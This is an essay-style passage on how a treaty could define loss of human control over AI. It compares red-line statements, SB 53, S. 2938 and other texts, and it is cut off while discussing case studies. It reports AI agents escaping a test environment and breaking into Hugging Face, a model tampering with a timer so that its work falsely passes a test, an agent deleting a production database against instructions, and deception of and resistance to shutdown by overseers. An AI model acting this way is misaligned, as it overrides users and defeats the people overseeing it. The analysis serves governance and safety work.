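# Defining loss of human control over AI in treaty language

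## What loss of control means and what a legal definition must do

In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Researchers have used the phrase for years. Heads of government now use it or similar phrases, and some want an international agreement on the subject. No treaty defines it, so a drafter who wants to use it in one has to settle how much control must be lost, who must have lost it, and for how long.

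A model's weights are the numbers that make up the model once training is over. Anyone with the file that contains them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model without the developer's help. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, so that it can take a series of actions without a person approving each one. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one in 2026, so the scope of a treaty that used the term without a date or a measure would change every few months without the treaty being amended.

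An AI agent that could reach its own weights might copy them to a computer its developer does not own. Switching off the original would then stop only one copy. This makes the problem different from that of a runaway machine such as a lathe, which stays in the workshop.

### Active and passive loss

The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence for governments, distinguishes between active and passive loss of control (summarised in Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). In the active form, an AI system evades or undermines human oversight, for example by disabling its own monitoring. This behaviour may arise by accident in training, or somebody may have designed it in. Drafters should account for both origins, because a definition limited to "unintended" behaviour would exclude a developer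 who deliberately built a system to resist shutdown.

In the passive form of loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems, out of trust or because their competitors are doing it, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Suppose a grid operator lets an AI system schedule its power stations. Ten years later, the system has never disobeyed anyone and its off switch still works. But the staff who could do the scheduling by hand have retired, so nobody dares to use the switch.

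Active and passive loss of control are very different in legal terms. Active loss happens on an identifiable date and usually leaves logs. Passive loss happens through a series of authorised decisions, none of which marks the moment when control was lost, so it is hard to prohibit and tempting to leave out of a definition. Uuk and colleagues exclude it, along with any loss of control in which the system does not pursue power, because they want to study the scenario with the most severe and least reversible consequences. That is reasonable for a study, but the drafters of a treaty with the same exclusions would need to state that it covered only part of the subject.

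The evidence for even the active form is still thin. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication (a system setting up working copies of itself without human direction). They rated loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence, not a probability. They found only two studies of autonomous replication, and the results conflicted. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review does not cover the latest technology. Still, nobody has yet observed the full form of what a drafter is trying to define, and some governments will raise this in negotiations.

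A definition also depends on whose control is meant. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's perspective, as a failure of implicit or intention-based control in which the developer can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does. These terms come from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who described four kinds of control in 2020. Under explicit control, a system follows orders to the letter. Under implicit control, it interprets them with common sense. Under intention-based control, it works out what the person giving them probably wants. Under delegated control, it acts on what it predicts people would approve of, without waiting for an order.

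This definition is serviceable for research but would fail almost at once as treaty text, because developers already cannot reliably predict everything a large model will do, and the same paper acknowledges that nobody can fully control a system with some autonomy. Defining control from the developer's viewpoint also causes problems. If a thief steals the weights and runs the model, the developer has lost control and the thief has gained it, which looks more like the theft of a weapon than a loss of human control. In the opposite case, a developer keeps perfect command of a system that the government of the country where it runs cannot stop. The test in a treaty between states probably has to be whether any identifiable person with the authority to stop the system can actually do so.

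### Operative language and its three jobs

Operative language is treaty or statute text that creates a duty, a prohibition or a trigger. A preamble or a statement of aims creates none of these. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", a sentence from a leaders' statement of September 2026, is worded like a command, but it is addressed to no one, so no one in particular can break it. An operative version would have to be closer to "each party shall notify the others within 24 hours of learning that an AI system in its jurisdiction is out of human control". This gives each party a duty and a deadline, but whether the duty applies in a given case depends on what "out of human control" means.

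A definition of loss of control can serve three purposes in a treaty. It can set the scope of a prohibition, so that a party that does what the definition covers is in breach. It can trigger a duty to notify other states or to respond. Or it can identify a risk that developers or governments must assess before any loss of control occurs. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to compliance with the AI Act, already uses the concept for the third purpose, listing loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess.

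The consequences of defining loss of control too broadly or too narrowly depend on what the definition is used for. If a risk category is too broad, a company writes some unnecessary documentation. If a notification trigger is too broad, officials make many unimportant calls, and the other side eventually stops answering. An over-broad prohibition can put a state in breach of international law because of a software bug, and its rivals may then claim a right to respond. A risk category that is too narrow leaves a danger unexamined, while a trigger that is too narrow means no call is made during the incident for which the parties built the channel.

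Defining loss of control as a state in which "developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour" works quite well for naming a risk, because it prompts developers to ask the right questions. If the same definition triggered a duty to notify, it would require a notification about nearly every large model in service, and if it were used as a prohibition, it would outlaw those models.

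A stricter wording has the opposite problem. Stix and colleagues (2025), whose work Uuk and colleagues draw on, grade loss of control by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and by persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). Their gravest grade, strict loss of control, is high on both. This is roughly what people fear, and a state could accept a ban on conduct likely to cause it. But it cannot serve as the trigger for a duty to notify, because nobody knows on the first day of an incident whether the consequences will persist, and by the time they do know, notification is useless. A ban on the outcome itself would also come too late, since a state that has already lost control of a system cannot comply. A prohibition has to cover earlier conduct that people can still decide against.

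So it may be a mistake to seek one definition for the whole treaty. The treaty could instead use a common core definition with different conditions for each purpose, but this would make the text longer and give negotiators more to disagree about.

### How states read a treaty, and what vagueness costs

Under the general rule in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty must be interpreted in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and any annexes, so a preamble affects how duties are interpreted even though it creates no duties itself. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one, which is why treaties include articles defining their terms.

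If a treaty did not define "control", the word would get its ordinary meaning, of which there are at least two. It can mean the power to stop something, in which case people control an AI system as long as someone can cut the electricity. It can also mean the power to make something do what one wants, and then people lose a little control whenever a model misinterprets an instruction. A tribunal could adopt either reading in good faith. The treaty's object and purpose would help it choose, but only if the parties had said plainly whether they were trying to prevent catastrophe or to promote trustworthy AI in general.

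The meaning of treaty terms also shifts after signature. In 2009 the International Court of Justice, in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation on the San Juan river, read the word "comercio" in an 1858 treaty to include carrying tourists. The judges reasoned that parties who use a generic term in a long-lasting treaty should expect its meaning to evolve. That change came over a century and a half, but the meaning of terms used for AI could change in two or three years.

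A state that wants to protect its sovereignty therefore judges a treaty by the broadest reading that others might plausibly press on it later. If "loss of control" might cover a malfunction in a military system, joining might mean disclosing that system, admitting inspectors to it, or answering an accusation of breach. A cautious government can stay out, or it can demand a clause that lets each party judge for itself whether an incident has occurred. Such a clause protects the government's sovereignty, but it also lets any party avoid its duty by deciding that no incident occurred.

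Diplomats have a reasonable case for using vague words, which attract signatures because each government can sign its own understanding of the text and let practice fill in the rest. This works for declarations, where a misreading has few consequences. It works much less well once a text includes reporting deadlines and verification, because a state can then be held to an interpretation it did not intend. A powerful state may accept that risk if it expects to win the arguments over interpretation, but smaller states have less reason to.

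### Five tests for a definition

These considerations yield five tests for any proposed wording.

1. Two honest readers, given the same facts, reach the same answer.
2. An outsider can observe the facts on which the answer depends.
3. The wording excludes ordinary failure, such as a crash, a bug or a wrong output.
4. The wording excludes delegated autonomy, meaning freedom of action that a person or institution has knowingly given to a system.
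5. A party cannot escape by relabelling the system or the event.

The first is difficult even for colleagues who share a method and have no national interest at stake. In the review by Uuk and colleagues, three co-authors independently scored each study against a fixed list of questions and settled their differences by majority vote. On situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances), their result was "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible".

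On the second test, the same paper warns that in the most severe scenarios people may be unable to detect an incident after deployment, or to attribute it to anyone. A definition based on what a system was trying to do is hard to apply in such cases. A definition based on whether an authorised person ordered a shutdown, and whether the system was still running an hour later, is easier to apply, provided that the developer keeps logs and lets somebody see them.

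The fourth test conflicts with covering the passive form of loss. Passive loss consists of delegation, so a clause that excludes everything people have knowingly delegated also excludes the grid operator's case. One option is to exclude delegation only while people can still take the decision back, which makes recoverability (whether people can regain control, how soon, and what they would have to give up) part of the definition. This makes the second test harder to meet, because outsiders cannot easily see whether a ministry could still do without its software.

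The fifth test sounds like a lawyer's worry. By the autumn of 2026 it had become a live one.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on the margins of the UN General Assembly. The signatories, among them the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, refer to AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. In July, for instance, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The signatories want governments to share reports of "serious safety incidents", and they want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when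 capability thresholds are crossed". They define neither phrase, although the first would determine which reports governments share and the second when the institution convenes states.

The United States and China were not part of the declaration (*Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, The Straits Times). Later that week in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" and a dialogue whose next exchange would take place by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council announced a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both versions.

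The difference may not matter, since the American side treats SI as a new word for the same technology. But "super intelligence" has an older meaning, a system far more capable than any human, and a government that didn't want to use the channel could argue that a rogue coding agent was AI but fell well short of SI. Neither government published a definition of an incident under either term. An opinion article in The Tribune, *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, compares the channel with the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The Greek news site InfoCom reported in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that it is also unclear what information each side would have to give the other.

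Britain, which had not signed the September statement when it came out, made its own proposal on 30 November. The government calls it the "Manchester Compact", and the Prime Minister's Office set out its aims in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its main principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and its four guardrails cover control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there must be "control at every level", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's technical body for AI risk, whose staff believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities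 could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

The first guardrail comes closest to a definition. It requires that AI does what we want, and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". This combines obedience, detection and intervention without specifying whether control is lost when one of them fails or only when all three do. If one is enough, a chatbot that misunderstands a question counts as a loss of control, and the guardrail fails the third test. The guardrail also doesn't define "we", which is a significant omission when twenty governments and a handful of companies are involved.

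None of this is binding. The compact is still a British proposal, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The leaders' summit is scheduled for 27–28 November 2027 in Manchester, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the summit and before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

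## The wordings that already exist: red-line statements, statutes and expert reports

Treaty drafters can borrow from what scientists, campaigners, legislators and officials have written since 2023 about AI escaping human control, often in sentences short enough to use in a treaty. These texts were written for different purposes, and most are not legally binding. California's SB 53 is a statute, and the EU's Code of Practice offers a way to comply with one. The others are advice, appeals or proposals.

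### Red lines from scientists and campaigners

A red line is a proposed limit that no AI system or developer may cross, whatever the benefit. The best-known set comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in October 2023. Participants at the first meeting warned that future systems might escape human control altogether. They proposed red lines that would require people to shut down any system that crossed one, and all its copies. Their statement appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

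The list itself came from the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines:

- No AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The line covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
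- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

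On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". That may have been politeness, and no government adopted the text.

The Beijing statement uses "loss of control" only to name a danger and does not define it. Its red lines describe behaviour instead, which suits a treaty because two governments can more easily agree that a system copied itself than that people had lost control of it. But the red lines mix two kinds of rule. Those on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a developer breaks them by building a system that has it, even if nobody uses the system. The one on power forbids actions that "unduly" increase a system's power, so nobody breaks it until the system acts, and even then somebody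 has to decide what "unduly" means.

All five lines also have the form "no AI system should", which puts the duty on software. The signatories addressed this in the second half of the statement by calling on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds and to make access to global markets depend on compliance. They also made developers responsible for showing convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. A treaty drafter could borrow at least as much from that half as from the five lines.

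The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, came closer to defining the condition. The signatories described loss of control as general-purpose AI running "outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks" (quoted in Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). They also declared that some existing systems showed the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety efforts, whereas earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future. The *Special Edition* (2025) newsletter from Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, lists the statement's three demands: safety assurance from frontier developers, research on AI that is safe by design, and global red lines on behaviour that outsiders can verify.

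The newest statement in the series, from the scientists' 2026 London meeting, shifts the focus to cyberattacks and biological misuse and mentions loss of control only among the broader challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### The campaign for an agreement by the end of 2026

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which they launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Their website, *We urgently call for international red lines to prevent unacceptable AI risks*, lists more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories want governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines, with robust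 enforcement, by the end of 2026.

The campaign does not endorse any specific red line, which probably helped it collect so many signatures, but its website offers examples. One, which clearly draws on the Beijing list, would prohibit systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another, the "termination principle", would prohibit systems that people cannot immediately terminate once meaningful human control over them is lost. It comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil-society text.

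The organisers also published a plan for meeting their deadline. States could endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva could produce a clear and verifiable list in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing ministers would launch them.

Governments have not followed this route. The New Delhi declaration has 91 endorsers but is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The United States endorsed it, yet the head of the American delegation told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI", as Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reported. Governments made little more progress over the summer. In the consultations before one international meeting,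 they were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The nearest thing to a success is the leaders' statement of September 2026, which stops well short of opening treaty negotiations and leaves its capability thresholds undefined. Governments had already made a similar commitment at the Seoul summit in 2024, where 27 of them and the EU undertook to develop shared thresholds for unacceptable risk, as Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported. Unless something changes in the last weeks of the year, the campaign's deadline will pass without an agreement.

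Experts have found it easier to agree on categories of risk. The organisers of the Global Call say that the same six, including loss of control, came up independently in every workshop they held. One workshop brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, and its report, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), has separate chapters on loss of control and on autonomous control of critical infrastructure. If a treaty copied that division, a case in which a grid operator hands scheduling to an AI system and can no longer take it back might count as an infrastructure problem. The definition of loss of control would then omit the passive form, even though nobody had argued for omitting it.

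### The European and American legal texts

The European Commission published the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI in 2025. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the Code's definition of loss of control, which covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A second sentence lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Because the verb is "may emerge from", the listed sources are not conditions, and a risk that arose in some other way would still count.

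*California SB 53*, enacted on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and loss of control appears in it twice.

Loss of control first appears in the definition of "catastrophic risk", which large developers must assess and publish a plan for managing. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Under this definition, evasion counts only if it could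 lead to harm on that scale.

The other entry point is "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
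- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a model copies its weights to a rented server abroad and then does nothing, the first three items do not apply, because nobody has been harmed. The developer has to report the event only if the model deceived the developer while copying the weights and the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Yet this is the sort of event a neighbouring state would most want to hear about early enough to find the server.

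The deception item applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers provoke deception on purpose to study it, and without this exception every successful experiment would become a reportable incident, which would give developers a reason to experiment less. A test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception of the developer, so the exception would not cover a model that deceived its developer during such a test. A treaty would need an exception at least this narrow, because the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test environment.

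SB 53 does not define "loss of control", and its procedure for updating definitions will not add a definition. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review three of the law's definitions every year, but all three concern which models and developers the law covers. One criterion for that review, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a definition applies, is still worth borrowing for a treaty.

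A treaty could not borrow the act's exclusion of lawful federal government activity from catastrophic risk. The exclusion makes sense for a state legislature, which has no power over the Pentagon, but in a treaty it would exempt most military and intelligence systems and let each government decide for itself what was lawful. New York's RAISE Act, a second state law on frontier models, takes effect in January 2027, and large American developers will then have to comply with both laws.

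The broadest American wording is in a bill. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), on the day California enacted SB 53. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and any developer that deployed an advanced system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill defines that as a scenario in which an AI system does any one of seven things:

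- (A) behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- (B) deviates from rules set by its designers or operators
- (C) alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- (D) operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended
- (E) pursues goals different from the ones they intended
- (F) subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- (G) "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

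The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as deception of designers or operators. Its examples include attempting to subvert a shutdown mechanism, so the definition overlaps with limb F.

### The International AI Safety Report and the Chinese texts

The definition closest to having government backing comes from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The 2025 edition defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems ending up "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published on 3 February 2026, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report has no legal force.

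The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities written by researchers who met in Singapore in 2025, uses almost the same words but has "human control" instead of "anyone's". The new edition, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. This suggests that scientists regard measuring the risk as unfinished work, so a drafter should be wary of any clause that depends on a measurement.

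The usual Chinese term for loss of control is 失控 (*shīkòng*), an everyday word that also describes a skidding car. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, official guidance first published in 2024 with a second version in 2025, lists preventing 失控 among its principles. In 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation given in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns for international limits on AI.

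It is not clear how much Xi meant by this. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comment from Stanford University, describes the speech as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. It also points to an essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal, which seemed to favour a wide notion of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. An earlier Chinese statement quoted by MIRI uses a much narrower notion, that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Passive loss of control would count as a loss of control under the wide notion but not the narrow one, because the grid operator's stop button still works.

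If a treaty's English and Chinese texts were equally authoritative, a tribunal applying the Vienna Convention would presume that "loss of control" and 失控 had the same meaning. That presumption would not help the tribunal much, since the terms are equally vague.

### The search for a common definition

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, looked for a definition that policymakers could use. They compared the definitions in the AI literature and found no consensus. Some authors reserve the term "loss of control" for systems more intelligent than humans, or for superintelligence, while Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Others write about losing oversight instead of losing control. Operators can lose oversight while keeping control. If the logging software fails, for example, they cannot see what the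 system is doing, but they can still switch it off.

Stix and colleagues then looked at industries with long experience of dangerous machines, but the results were less useful. In aviation, "loss of control" can mean that an aircraft has departed from its intended flight path, or that a remote pilot cannot command a drone. In the nuclear industry, it can refer to a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or to a licensed radioactive source that has gone missing. The American defence documents they read use it for an adversary taking over a weapon, stolen information, mishaps in air combat and interference with command and control. The researchers concluded that these meanings were too varied to help much with AI, and that none of the industries had yet had to deal with a system that might itself cause the loss of control.

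That conclusion is fair, but the same evidence is somewhat encouraging for a drafter. Pilots and nuclear inspectors manage without a common definition because each rule defines the phrase for its own purpose. A missing radioactive source and an exploding reactor call for different responses, and nobody insists on the same wording for both. The drone rule is also close to what a treaty needs, since an observer can check whether a pilot can command an aircraft.

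Stix and colleagues next looked at the concrete scenarios AI researchers describe when they write about loss of control. Most of the 130 works they reviewed did not use the phrase. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, and 12 of these were specific enough for an estimate of economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, and the others included two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war and a cybersecurity incident. The estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion. One of the four definitions, from S. 2938, covers almost any AI failure, so the count of 40 may be too high. The 12 specific scenarios are better evidence, but they still range from a severe blackout to human extinction.

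### Four questions that separate the texts

The wordings differ mainly in whose control is lost, which abilities people lose, whether the loss must be irreversible, and whether anyone must be harmed.

| Text | Whose control | What people lose | Irreversible? | Harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans, unspecified | Reliable direction, modification or shutdown (any one) | No | No |
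| International AI Safety Report (2025 edition) | Everyone's | Control in general | Nearly: "no clear path" back | No |
| IDAIS Shanghai statement | Everyone's | Control in general | Not stated | Risk of catastrophe |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Developer's or user's | Control, undefined | No | Risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53, critical safety incident (loss-of-control item) | Not stated | Control, undefined | No | Death or bodily injury |
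| S. 2938 | Designers' or operators' | Obedience, intended scope or goals, oversight or shutdown (any one) | No | In one limb of seven |

Whether a definition refers to "anyone's control" or the developer's control determines whether it covers a stolen model run by the thief. Under the Safety Report's wording, people have not lost control, because the thief has it. Under S. 2938, the answer depends on whether a thief can be an "operator", which the bill does not define. No definition in the table refers to a person with the authority to stop the system, which is probably the test a treaty between states needs. None refers to the government of the country where the system runs, though the Beijing red line on deception does mention regulators.

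The three abilities in the EU definition differ in how easily an outsider can check them. An inspector can check whether people can shut a model down by watching them try. Whether they can "reliably direct" it is harder to check, because no model follows every instruction, and the parties would have to agree on an acceptable rate of failure. A drafter who wants two honest readers to agree on whether control has been lost will therefore lean towards shutdown, but that test would miss a system that stops when told to and ignores other instructions until then.

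Barrett and colleagues found that researchers disagree about whether loss of control is itself a harm. Some say it is, but the more common view is that it is a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm, much as a car with failed brakes is dangerous before it hits anything. Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as the result of a breakdown in control, so the loss of control comes before any injury. The loss-of-control item in SB 53 covers only cases where death or injury has already occurred. This makes the item easy to apply, since courts know how to establish death and injury, but a treaty that used it as a trigger for notification would not require states to notify others until after people had been hurt.

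### A model that cheats on a test

Stix and colleagues use a simple case to show how much the EU Code and the Safety Report differ. A user asks a model to make a program run faster, and the model tampers with the timer so that the program only appears faster and gets a high score on the test.

Under the EU wording, one could argue that the user is unable to reliably direct the model, because it did something other than what she wanted. She can still modify it or shut it down, but the "or" in the definition means that losing any one of these abilities is enough. On this reading, people are already losing control of AI in products on sale. The Safety Report's definition does not cover the case, even on its broadest reading, because the user has a clear path to regaining control. She can stop the run, protect the timer and start again within a few minutes.

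The result is the same for a more damaging example that Stix and colleagues mention, in which a coding system wiped an entire production database after its users had told it not to change anything. The data may have been unrecoverable, but nothing suggests that people couldn't regain control of the agent. "No clear path" refers to recovering control, and a system can do permanent damage while remaining easy to switch off.

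The EU definition has a reasonable defence. One act of cheating does not prove that people have lost the ability to direct a model reliably. The definition also appears in a list of systemic risks, and a regulator who read it in that context would be unlikely to pursue a developer over a falsified timer. But a treaty that borrowed the sentence would lose that context, and a hostile government could press the literal reading.

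The Safety Report's wording has the opposite weakness. As Stix and colleagues point out, it leaves open whether loss of control includes cases in which recovery is possible but extremely difficult and costly. It also doesn't specify when to judge whether control can be recovered. If an agent were running on rented machines in three countries, each hosting company could in principle switch off its share, so there would be a path to regaining control. But on the first night, nobody would know whether the companies would respond or whether the agent was also running in a fourth country. A government that preferred not to notify could still claim that the path was clear.

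### The word "or" in S. 2938

The same "or" has larger effects in S. 2938, because it joins seven limbs, some of them very broad. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot might answer a question about a rival's prices after its operator told it never to discuss competitors. The chatbot has then deviated from a rule established by its operator, which satisfies limb B. One limb is enough, so this is a "loss-of-control scenario" and therefore an "adverse AI incident". The chatbot doesn't have to be powerful, because the bill defines an "artificial intelligence system" as any model, program or tool in the field.

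The words "harmful to humanity" appear inside limb G, after a semicolon and an "or", so the natural reading is that they qualify that limb alone. A lawyer for the shop could argue that they apply to all seven limbs, because limb G begins with "otherwise", which may imply that the first six are also meant as examples of behaviour harmful to humanity. A court that wanted to avoid an absurd result might accept that argument.

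The definition's breadth does limited harm in the bill itself, which only orders tests of advanced systems and would not punish the chatbot's owner. But the Department of Energy would have to estimate how likely each system is to cause an adverse incident. Since any widely used model will eventually break some rule, the estimated likelihood would be close to 100% for all of them, and the estimates could not be used to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

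Changing "or" to "and" would not improve the definition, because a system would then have to satisfy all seven limbs. One that resisted shutdown in a fully predictable way would not satisfy limb G, so the definition would not cover it. A drafter would do better to start from limb C, on unauthorised changes to safety constraints, and limb F, on subverting oversight or shutdown. These two describe interference with the means of control, while the other five mostly describe a product that doesn't work as intended.

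## Ten cases that a definition must sort

The existing definitions disagree about fairly simple cases, such as a chatbot that breaks a shop's rules or a thief who runs a stolen model. Anyone proposing a new definition needs to test it on cases fixed in advance, so that nobody can choose cases that favor it. Six of the ten cases here happened, and the other four are hypothetical because nobody has yet observed the events that a catastrophe treaty would mainly address.

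"Catastrophe" also needs a rough meaning, and the grades that Stix and colleagues use supply one. Their lowest grade, deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. The next, bounded loss of control, covers events that cause great damage and are hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. They separate the two at the level of economic damage that the US government uses to define a national-level event. A treaty confined to catastrophe should exclude deviation and cover everything above it, including events that have not yet done their damage.

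A case therefore counts as a loss of control here if an AI system is running, it could do damage on that scale, and nobody with the authority to stop it can do so without causing a catastrophe. The answers in the table are the author's judgement, since no court or government has ruled on whether any of these cases was a loss of control. Cases 5, 8, 9 and 10 are disputed, and a reasonable reader could answer any of them differently.

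| Case | Who could stop it | How long stopping took | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Morris worm, 1988 | Administrators, machine by machine | A few days | No |
| 2. Knight Capital, 2012 | The firm | About 45 minutes | No |
| 3. Deleted database, 2025 | The user | The deletion was over before he knew of it | No |
| 4. Bun port, 2026 | The engineer | He could halt it at any time | No |
| 5. Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | OpenAI; Hugging Face on its own servers | Eight days from the break-in until OpenAI began stopping runs | No, but notify (disputed) |
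| 6. Anthropic's misconfigured tests, 2026 | Anthropic and its testing partner | Runs lasted 10 to 34 hours and nobody noticed | No |
| 7. Stolen weights (hypothetical) | The state that stole them | It could halt them at any time | No |
| 8. State cyber agent (hypothetical) | Nobody, once the recall fails | Not achieved | Yes (disputed) |
| 9. Copies on rented servers (hypothetical) | Nobody | Not achieved | Yes (disputed) |
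| 10. Dependent power grid (hypothetical) | The operator, at the price of a long blackout | About three years to do it safely | Yes (disputed) |

The last three cases are the only ones that count as loss of control, and all are hypothetical and disputed. A definition that excluded every case would still sort seven of the ten correctly, so a high score means little unless the definition includes some of those three.

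### Cases 1 to 3: software that went wrong

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a small program that copied itself between computers over the internet. He had misjudged how often it should copy itself onto machines that already had it, so it spread much faster than he intended and slowed many machines to a standstill. The usual rough estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris had no way to recall the worm. He and a friend sent out instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late to help. University programmers analyzed the worm and circulated fixes, and administrators cleaned up their machines over the next few days.

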